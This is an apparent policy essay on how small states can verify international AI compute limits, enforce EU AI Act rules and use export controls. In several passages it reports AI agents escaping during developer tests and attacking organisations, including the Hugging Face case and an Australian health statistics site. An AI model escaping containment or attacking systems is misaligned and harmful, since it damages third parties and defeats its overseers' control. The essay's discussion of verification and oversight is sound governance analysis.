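If the United States and China both thought a certain kind of model too dangerous to build, each would want the other to hold back. But neither would want to hold back alone, because it would give up an advantage and someone else might build the model anyway. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that states may therefore refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that others are doing the same. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about a pause in 2025, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused,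 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Chip makers would also gain from reliable checks. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries, which stops harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues think American companies could sell more if their government could see what buyers did with the chips.

Better verification methods would matter most to a government that already wanted a limit on AI but feared that others would cheat. Even perfect inspection would not overcome other obstacles, such as the Trump administration's objection to global rules.

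### What a check has to establish

Inspectors would have to establish where AI chips are, what their owners are using them for, and whether developers tested their models as they claim. A government could open every known data centre to inspectors and train its best model in a secret one. Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they would have to check how they are used, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. And a developer that trains openly could still test a weak version of its model and release a stronger one.

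Verifying limits on AI is harder than verifying limits on nuclear missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can measure the danger of an AI model, so most proposals count the computing operations used in training. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Inspectors might therefore prove that a developer had stayed below a limit without anyone knowing whether the limit was low enough to be safe.

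### The main methods

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware methods by how ready they are. The first four ratings below are Ansari's. The fifth is based on Cankaya and colleagues' description of their own design, and the last comes from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | who should have each chip, and where | near-term | misses chips that were smuggled earlier |
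| Data-centre inspection | which chips are there | usable now | needs many staff and leaves gaps between visits |
| Power monitoring | whether large-scale computing is going on | usable now for rough checks | confuses AI training with other heavy computing |
| Repeating parts of a training run | whether a developer trained a model as declared | needs research | exact repetition is difficult |
| Network monitoring | whether data entering and leaving match the declared work | design stage | misses work whose results stay inside |
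| Whistleblowers and interviews | almost any violation | usable now | depends on people who are willing to talk |

To set up a register, chip makers would give each chip an identifier and report the buyer. Later owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped it, and inspectors would compare the entries with what they found. Fewer than two dozen plants made the more advanced kinds of chip in 2023, so production is fairly easy to monitor. But the register would start with large gaps because of the chips already smuggled into China.

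Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends a coded question that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within two milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. Small countries could easily host some of them, and Beijing might object less to a server in Switzerland than to one in Virginia.

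In a data centre, inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and examine the cables, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors install their own cameras to check that nobody swaps chips or changes the cabling between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection as relatively established, but cameras cannot show what the chips are computing.

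Power meters can help detect a large training run, because it draws a lot of electricity steadily for a long time. But so does a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power readings would raise false alarms. Software that also uses network and chip data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tried to fool it. Even without attempts to fool it, if the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless jobs, a data centre running a thousand harmless jobs a week would have to explain fifty of them. Researchers are now studying more precise signals. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip in a laboratory, a much simpler setting than a building with 100,000 chips.

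Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring network traffic with a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device creates a hash of all passing data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data are altered but doesn't reveal their contents. Inspectors keep the fingerprints, while the data stay with the operator. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the data centre's computation and reports only whether it matches what the operator declared.

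Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* records, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance, however much data the centre handles. The device also rewrites unused parts of each data packet and evens out the timing, since an operator could otherwise hide messages in either. Each side can watch the signals through simple optical splitters, so the two sides do not need a processor that both trust. But the device cannot find a second data centre, and someone still has to guard the building against hidden cables and transmitters.

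Inspectors would confirm a training run in a similar way, without seeing the model. The developer saves copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals, records the data used in between, and gives inspectors the fingerprints of these files. The inspectors choose a few intervals. For each one, a small cluster that both sides trust starts from the saved copy, repeats the training and compares the result with the next copy. The same cluster could run an agreed safety test on the final model, so that a company could not publish results from a different model.

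This method still needs research because the same computation can give slightly different results each time. A repetition may therefore not exactly match even a truthful record, and a dishonest developer could hide something within the permitted difference. Baker and colleagues also want better ways to detect data and code designed to make a false record look real.

### What one draft agreement would require

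Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have written a complete draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². In realistic use, sixteen H100 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. The draft therefore leaves groups of up to sixteen chips alone and puts every larger group in a declared facility. Inspectors would need:

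- a register of these chips within 120 days, with their locations, serial numbers and connections, updated every 90 days
- two weeks' notice before anyone moves chips, and supervision when anyone destroys them
- a way to reach every facility within 12 hours from an international airport
- cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic
- the code and data for every training run between the two limits
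- repeat runs of work that the operator has declared

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each of these training runs on site and in writing. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

The draft is useful because it shows negotiators what is missing. Few companies would let a rival country's inspectors read their code, so a method that needed only fingerprints would remove a serious objection. The draft also depends on finding hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find one with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

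Its focus on training is already a weakness. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so inspectors looking for forbidden training would have found nothing wrong beforehand. Scher and colleagues concede that checking what existing models are doing is much harder than checking whether someone is creating a new one.

Small countries would notice the burden too, because a university with three eight-chip servers in one building would have to declare them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, also expects smaller countries to hesitate because monitoring states outside the agreement would be expensive for them. It proposes that richer members share the cost.

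### Sweden and the detection of nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree how many inspections they would need to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Sweden was neutral and sat on the disarmament committee in Geneva. It had dropped its plans for a nuclear bomb in the 1960s, and its defence research institute employed good seismologists, who ran a station at Hagfors.

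In 1976 Sweden proposed a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could detect explosions together, and the committee set it up that July. The group had to stay out of politics, so it could describe what a network would detect but not judge whether that was good enough for a treaty. This restriction made it easier for American and Soviet scientists to keep working together in the early 1980s, when relations between their governments were very bad. The group was always chaired by Swedes, first Ulf Ericsson and then Ola Dahlman, and the Norwegian Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary.

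The group designed a network in which national stations sent readings in a common format to data centres, which combined them to locate each event. It tested the design three times. In late 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic readings for two months over the communication network of the world's weather services. The experts concluded that they needed the full recordings as well, and exchanged these in a second test in 1991. Having four data centres, one of them in Stockholm, analyse the results proved cumbersome, so the group used a single centre near Washington for the third test, which began in January 1995.

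By then governments had started to negotiate a complete test ban, and they took over much of the group's design. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, twenty years after the group's first meeting. It has not entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and many of its opponents said they doubted that compliance could be verified. The monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

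### Norway, Britain and the dismantling of warheads

In 2007 Norway and Britain began working on how Britain could prove to other countries that it had dismantled a nuclear warhead. Britain is not allowed to help countries without nuclear weapons make them, so Norwegian inspectors could not look inside a warhead.

Engineers from both countries built an "information barrier", a radiation detector in a closed box. The box compares the radiation from an object with an agreed standard and shows only a green or red light. The inspectors need to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green, and the host needs to be sure that it does not reveal the measurements. The engineers therefore designed it together and kept it simple enough for both sides to examine.

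They held their first full exercise in Norway in June 2009, with the roles reversed. Norwegians played a country with nuclear weapons, and the British played inspectors from a country without them. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead. The inspectors followed its container through each stage of a pretend dismantlement, using seals and cameras to make sure nobody opened or swapped it. In a second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, Norwegians practised inspecting a sensitive site whose guards limited what they could see.

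The two teams showed that inspectors can follow a sealed object through a secret facility without learning how it works. They did not fully work out how inspectors could know that the object was a real warhead. Sweden and the United States later joined them, and the four countries held a larger exercise at a British air force base in 2017. Nineteen years after the project began, no treaty requires inspectors to confirm that a warhead has been dismantled.

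Small states are well suited to this work. A few engineers can do it without anyone's permission. A country with no frontier laboratory has no valuable models to protect, so it can let foreigners examine its equipment more freely. And neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a device that the other has built alone. As a NATO member, Norway would benefit from a partner outside the alliance, such as Singapore or Switzerland.

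### What rivals can safely share

Working with a rival on AI safety can be dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas: verification methods, shared protocols, common infrastructure and model evaluations. For each, it considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

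Researchers judged verification and protocols easier to share than evaluations and computing infrastructure. A method for confirming how much computing power somebody used does not make a model more capable, whereas evaluators learn how to get the best performance out of a model and could pass that knowledge on. Computers built for joint safety research could also train a dangerous system. Some evaluations are less sensitive than others, since testing whether a model gives biased answers reveals far less than testing whether it can attack a power grid.

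Verification has its own risks. Inspectors counting chips may also notice how the building is protected, and an engineer who helps design a verification device could hide a flaw that later lets his government cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people to find faults. They base their conclusions on argument rather than trials, and all 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so Chinese officials might weigh the risks differently. But at an unofficial meeting in Venice, Western and Chinese academics had also identified verification as a possible area for cooperation.

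### A trial in one data centre

A small country could test several of these methods at once by setting aside 256 H100 chips in a national computing centre for a month. The chips would cost about eight million dollars to buy at 2025 prices, but a government that already had them would lose only a month's use.

One team would run the centre and declare its work each day. On randomly chosen days, it would secretly train a model while claiming only to answer users' questions. A training run on 256 chips could pass the lower limit in the Scher draft in about eleven hours. A second team, with inspectors from several countries, would use a chip list, cameras, power meters and a network device to identify the days on which the first team had cheated. Outside engineers would try to break the equipment.

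After a month, the organisers would know how much cheating the inspectors had missed, how often they had accused honest operators, how many staff the inspection had needed and how much it had slowed the centre down. The inspectors could also list everything they had learned by accident, such as the layout of the alarms, and the hosts could use the list to improve the rules. Ansari found that no figures on false alarms exist even for simple power monitoring, so publishing the exercise's figures would be a useful contribution.

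The trial would not show whether a country had a second data centre hidden in a mountain, or whether the methods would work with 100,000 chips or against an intelligence service with years to prepare. The hosts would also have agreed to be inspected, which the American and Chinese governments have not. American and Chinese scientists could be invited to join the inspectors, but export rules might limit what the Chinese scientists could handle.

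### Whether the methods can be ready in time

Twenty years would be far too long for AI. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Meanwhile, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make a register harder to keep. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that, after a period of development, owners could add such controls to existing chips within one or two years, provided governments already knew where the chips were.

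The slow progress in the nuclear cases is less discouraging than it looks, because much of the delay was political. The Swedish-led group carried out its first test ten years before governments began to negotiate the treaty. The superpowers moved quickly when they wanted results. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each country's scientists could measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and both teams had done so by the following September. This experiment helped settle how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which then took effect in 1990.

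A small country should therefore begin with equipment that works with existing chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Making it reliable would take longer, but a country that started now could perhaps have a device worth testing against attacks by the end of 2027.

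*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes practising verification on American export controls, which already need ways to check where chips are and who uses them. This would provide customers and money sooner than a treaty would. It could also persuade China that the equipment was meant to enforce American sanctions, so a neutral host would have to publish the designs and let Chinese engineers test them too.

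A government can also misuse better verification methods at home, since seeing every large computation gives it a new way to control its companies and citizens. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A small country could build these limits into the first prototype, while the design is still easy to change. It would then have to keep paying the same few engineers for years without knowing whether anyone would negotiate, as Sweden did with its seismologists.

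## Setting rules together with a larger market

Verification helps only if rival powers first agree on a limit, which the United States and China have not done. Any government can pass a market-access condition without their agreement. This is a rule that a company may sell a product in a country or bloc only if it meets set requirements. But developers will not change how they work for five million customers, so a small nation has to write such rules with a larger market or adopt that market's rules. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act has imposed duties on makers of the most capable models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those that fail to meet them since August 2026.

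### What a market is worth to a developer

A developer has a financial reason to comply with a country's rule when

*s* × *R* × *m* > *C*

Here *s* is the country's share of the developer's revenue, *R* is the developer's total yearly revenue, *m* is its profit margin on sales in the country, and *C* is the yearly cost of complying. The left side is the profit the developer would lose by leaving. The margin should leave out the cost of training the model, which the developer pays whether or not it sells there, so even a company that loses money overall may lose profit by leaving.

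Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and a margin of 20 percent, and a new rule on outside tests and audits would cost it $100 million a year. These figures and those in the table are invented for illustration.

| Market | Share of revenue | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country of five million | 0.2% | $20 million | $100 million | leaves |
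| Ten such countries with one rule | 2% | $200 million | $100 million | complies |
| A bloc as large as the EU | 20% | $2 billion | $100 million | complies |

The developer breaks even on complying if the market provides 1 percent of its revenue. The ten countries pass that threshold only if their rules are identical, because the developer can then do the work once. If each country wrote its own version, at a cost to the developer of $100 million each, the developer would have reason to leave all ten. Only the large bloc, not the ten countries, could make the developer hold back every new model for months of testing, which might cost a billion dollars a year.

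Complying with a rule costs a developer much less if it has already done the work for another government. If it already writes safety reports for Brussels, sending them to a small country's government might cost $5 million, and the $20 million at stake there would be enough to make that worthwhile. A small country can therefore copy a large market's rule much more easily than go beyond it. But copying also achieves less, since the developer would have done most of the work anyway.

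Developers can also release a product elsewhere first and comply with the larger market's rules later. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, while it answered questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. A delay like this may improve a product's privacy settings, but it does little to reduce catastrophic risk, because a criminal can use the model from a country where it is already available.

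Some companies would rather withdraw than comply. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a Canadian law. It may also have considered the cost of other governments copying the law if it gave in. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy in March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, but restored it four weeks later with an age check and clearer information for users, both cheap to add.

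It also matters whether complying with one market's rules makes a model safer elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. The first is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans, so the rest of the world gains little. The second is that European safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost more than using the safer one everywhere. The second view is more convincing for safeguards built into a model, such as a refusal to help with pathogens. The first is probably right about test reports, which a company can easily send to one government and withhold from another.

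### What EU law requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. As Arab48 explains, developers of these models must also:

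- evaluate them, including by organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse them
- assess and reduce the risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that developers have to address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

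The law leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Signatories can use it to show that they meet their legal duties. Schwab and colleagues point out that there is no official technical standard for these models yet, so the most detailed requirements apply only to companies that chose to accept them. The law also does not require developers to use outside testers.

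The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The hypothetical developer above would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. If breaking the rules would save it $100 million a year, that fine would deter it as long as it put the chance of having to pay at 7 percent or more each year.

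### Enforcement so far

The Commission had a weak start. In May 2026 it held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, but market rules also give a government little leverage over a company that is not trying to sell its product, and Anthropic was offering Mythos only to selected partners.

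On 29 August, four weeks after gaining the power to do so, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, this second set was about transparency and copyright, although Arab48 connects the 30 companies with safety measures. The number of companies is therefore weak evidence of how widely the Commission is checking for catastrophic risk.

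In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had attacked other organisations during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Some reports in October, including *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), already called this an investigation, but on 4 December a Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has not fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for these models.

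The two companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a product goes on sale and the agents were being tested when they escaped. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources add that the companies may have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accept only the official's argument, the law will apply to a test only after it has gone wrong, too late for a containment rule to prevent the damage. If they reject both arguments, the law will not cover such tests.

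The Commission has shown in other fields that it will confront American companies, fining Google €890 million in July under a competition law for digital markets. But it has enforced competition law for decades and has had these AI powers for four months. It is building secure facilities to test AI models itself, etailment reports, but there is no public evidence that it has yet made a developer change or postpone a frontier model for safety reasons.

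### How few countries have binding rules

Schwab and four colleagues surveyed twenty middle-power jurisdictions, searching for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They used only the original texts and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction. They recorded that a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject only after completing a standard search. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents.

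Only 85 of these provisions are binding and in force. The EU has 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8, and about half the jurisdictions have none of their own. Even the binding ones rarely apply to the companies that build models. Britain's twelve are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on model developers. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those apply to developers, one in EU law and one in South Korea's AI law. According to the survey's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, but its detailed findings suggest that South Korea does.

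The rules also differ in ways that would hinder a coalition. South Korea's strictest category starts at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European figure, and covers a model only if it is also state-of-the-art and could cause severe harm. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be in the EU's strict category but not South Korea's. Most other jurisdictions use no threshold and instead describe the kind of AI they cover, often by what it produces.

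Singapore, the smallest country in the sample, has 13 documents with 27 provisions but does not legally require developers to test their models. Switzerland has one relevant document, and an expert who reviewed the Swiss findings thought the country was relying on EU law to protect it too.

These counts were bound to make the EU look thorough, because Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on its AI Act. The counts also measure what the texts require, not what companies do. Japan has no binding provision in the survey, but an expert on the country told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

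### Reporting serious incidents

A duty to report incidents works only if it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to a company that doesn't report. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting, 19 of which specify no consequence for failing to report. The only ones that bind AI providers are European.

| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
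|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | AI Office | serious incident | "without undue delay" | fine |
| Brazil, AI used in courts | another public body | adverse event | 72 hours | order to correct |
| South Korea, financial companies | financial supervisor | actual or possible incident that could threaten the system | "immediately" | none |
| India, cyber incidents | national cyber response team | includes AI-assisted attacks | six hours | none stated |

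The EU's Code of Practice fills part of the gap in the first row. Its signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. No jurisdiction in the survey imposes a binding duty to report near misses. Only the developer sees a near miss, and the Code lets it judge for itself whether the incident matters enough to tell the AI Office.

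A small government could ask every developer that sells to its ministries for a copy of any incident report that concerns its residents. The developer would already have written most of these reports, so sharing them would take little extra work. Australia waited about three months to hear about the agent on its health statistics site, and a contract with a reporting deadline would have given it grounds to complain.

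Schwab and colleagues found no organization responsible for comparing incident reports from different companies. If the same failure appeared in three companies' models, each company might treat it as an isolated accident. A few small states could set up a joint office to pool the reports they receive and look for such patterns. Companies would worry that details of unfixed flaws could leak, so the office would need good security and a rule on what it may publish.

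### Routes for a small state

EU members have the most influence. The Council, where their governments vote, can usually pass single-market laws with 15 of the 27 governments if those 15 represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Ireland has little more than 1 percent of the population but counts as one government, just as Germany does. Every member also takes a six-month turn chairing the Council's negotiations, as Denmark did in late 2025 and Ireland is doing now. A small member with two or three well-prepared officials could propose a clause on how developers must isolate agents during tests, to close the gap the companies' lawyers have found.

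Ireland has had more direct power over privacy. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish regulator often takes the lead for the whole EU, and it questioned Google about Bard in that role. The regulator does not have this role for general-purpose models, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises them.

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Their experts can advise the Commission while it drafts a law, but they have no vote on it. A joint committee then decides whether to add the law to the EEA agreement, and if it does, the three countries put it into national law. This took a little over two years from the EU's adoption of the law for data protection, and ten years for a package of energy laws. The countries can refuse a law, as Norway did with a postal directive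 in 2011, but the EU may then suspend related parts of the agreement. Norway accepted the directive two years later under a new government.

Norway needs to adopt the EU's AI rules quickly. If an AI agent broke into a Norwegian hospital's computer systems before then, the EU's AI Office would have less reason to investigate, because the hospital is outside the EU. Norway also needs a seat, even without a vote, wherever European authorities exchange incident reports.

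Countries outside both groups can copy the law. Chile's government proposed a bill modelled closely on it, but universities, companies and campaigners all opposed the text at public hearings, and the bill has been before the legislature since 2024. Copying the whole law is also a lot of work for a small administration. Adopting the EU's definitions as they change and accepting the same documents would be simpler, though parliament would have less control over its own law.

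The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on the technology. Costa Rica and Uruguay helped negotiate it, although neither is in Europe. Members must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The text does not mention loss of control over AI or AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that joining creates no specific duty for general-purpose models. For reducing catastrophic risks, the convention is mainly useful as a place to propose an additional protocol on frontier models. Negotiators could build on the existing treaty and its members' regular meetings.

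A government could also recognise another body's tests. Singapore's medicines regulator offers a shorter review for drugs that certain foreign regulators have already approved, and a small country could treat AI models the same way. There is little to recognise at present, because the British institute looks for dangers but does not certify that a model is safe, and most provisions in the survey specify a type of test but not the result needed to pass. Recognition will become a good option once a larger authority starts to issue clear decisions.

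Governments can set conditions for the AI they buy. Companies that sell generative AI to Japan's government must pass tests and repeat them after a major update. Financial supervisors in several countries have told banks how to manage AI risks, and banks tend to follow such advice because supervisors have power over them. A small country can do both without a new AI law, but a frontier developer will respond only if many other buyers ask for the same thing.

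### Pooling markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose doing this on a much larger scale. In an October 2026 commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, they propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU open their combined markets only to companies whose models have passed mandatory tests before release and independent audits. The countries would also share test facilities and set up a common system for monitoring and reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want the coalition to have an agenda ready for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

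The proposal goes beyond current EU law, which does not require independent audits. The combined size of these markets supports the proposal, because few developers could afford to lose all of them at once. Brookings also lists market scale among the collective strengths of Europe, Japan, South Korea and others. An adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* suggested that one country acting alone would have little influence. If Canada's prime minister alone called for a pause in AI development, the adviser said, "nothing would happen".

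The coalition would be hard to hold together. Each government would gain by letting its own companies use an unsafe model while the others blocked it, so a developer could offer one large member early access in return for an exception. India and Brazil also have less to gain from strict rules if their main worry is falling behind. The United States might also form a coalition first. BetaKit reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition around the time of the G7 summit in June, and that Carney reportedly accepted that the United States could lead one.

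A small nation would add almost nothing to the coalition's market share. It could contribute more by drafting the common rule, since the ten countries in the example above had leverage only because they asked for the same thing. Five small states could agree on one audit form and one list of accepted auditors within a year, and larger countries could adopt both without choosing between a Japanese and a European version.

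### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht, the policy analyst who thinks middle powers should concentrate on how AI is deployed, rejects this approach. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that a condition for entering a vital market is in effect a rule about development, because companies will not build a separate product to meet it, and that American governments will therefore treat it as foreign control of an American industry. He thinks such rules worked best when few people were paying attention, as with European data protection law, and that they no longer go unnoticed. A developer can ask Washington for help when a requirement becomes annoying enough.

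He also thinks the attempt does harm, because opponents in the United States can dismiss safety measures as European ideas, and safety advocates in middle powers lose credibility when they ask a government to use its limited influence on a global cause. He would rather advocates helped these countries defend themselves against criminals who use AI, develop protective technology and avoid economic decline.

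Leicht wrote before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, and events since then only partly support him. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and both replied. Leicht doubts that European law adds much to California's Senate Bill 53, but companies report incidents under that bill to a Californian agency, which has no duty to a hospital in Dublin or Tallinn. But the Commission has so far asked only for information. Leicht predicted that enforcement would fail once it became a burden, and a large fine or an order to change a model would be the first real test of that prediction.

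His argument about wasted influence applies most strongly to a small country that tries to organise a new coalition. It applies much less to one that adopts European rules, since this takes few officials and most of the political consequences fall on the larger market. Adopting the rules also leaves time for the defensive work he recommends. Most middle powers have already moved towards his position, as Schwab and colleagues observe, since the great majority of their rules apply to the use of AI rather than its development.

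### The risk of American retaliation

President Trump has repeatedly used trade to fight foreign rules on technology companies. In June 2025 he broke off talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. In December 2025 his government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase these tensions.

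A small country acting alone would risk far more than the developer. Suppose it exports goods worth $6 billion a year to the United States. An extra 10 percent tariff could cost up to $600 million a year, thirty times the profit the hypothetical developer would lose by leaving. Few finance ministers would accept that risk for a rule the company could avoid by leaving.

EU members are better protected because they negotiate on trade together and can threaten tariffs of their own. But they also share the punishment for rules some of them did not want, which may make governments cautious. Ireland, for example, depends heavily on American companies and on exports to the United States. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU's customs union, so the United States could single them out even for a rule they had copied from the EU.

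Small states can reduce the risk by choosing rules that American companies have already accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice and promised in Paris to let outside experts evaluate their models, so a government that asks for the same reports and evaluations gives them little reason to complain to the US government. It should make the same demands of Chinese and European developers, and keep these demands separate from digital taxes, which have provoked the sharpest reactions. If a rule would force a company to hold back a model, a small country should introduce it only on the same day as the EU or several other large markets.

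## Applying economic pressure

Besides setting market-access conditions, governments can refuse to export something that AI developers need, or threaten another government with sanctions until it restrains its companies. These are the most confrontational options short of force, and the Netherlands has more experience with them than most countries of its size. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and since 2019 the Dutch government has restricted what it may sell to China, mostly at American request. The Dutch are now resisting an American bill that would make them restrict sales further. A group of researchers wants middle powers to go much further and jointly isolate any country that tries to build superintelligence.

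### How the Dutch license ASML's machines

An ASML machine uses light to project the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it sells some immersion machines there.

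A very small administration could run the Dutch licensing system for advanced chipmaking equipment. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) bars companies from exporting listed equipment from the Netherlands to a country outside the EU without a licence from the trade minister. The exporter applies to customs and names the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the equipment. The minister may attach conditions to a licence and may later withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy alone. Officials expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, costing companies no more than €54,000 a year.

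An immersion machine needs a licence if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align each new layer with the one below to within 1.5 nanometres. Officials calculate the feature size as *K* × *λ* / *NA*, where *K* is fixed at 0.25, *λ* is the wavelength of the light, and *NA* describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Immersion machines typically use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an *NA* of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres, well under the limit. Whether a machine needed a licence therefore depended on its alignment accuracy, and the rule covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models but not the slightly less accurate 1970i and 1980i.

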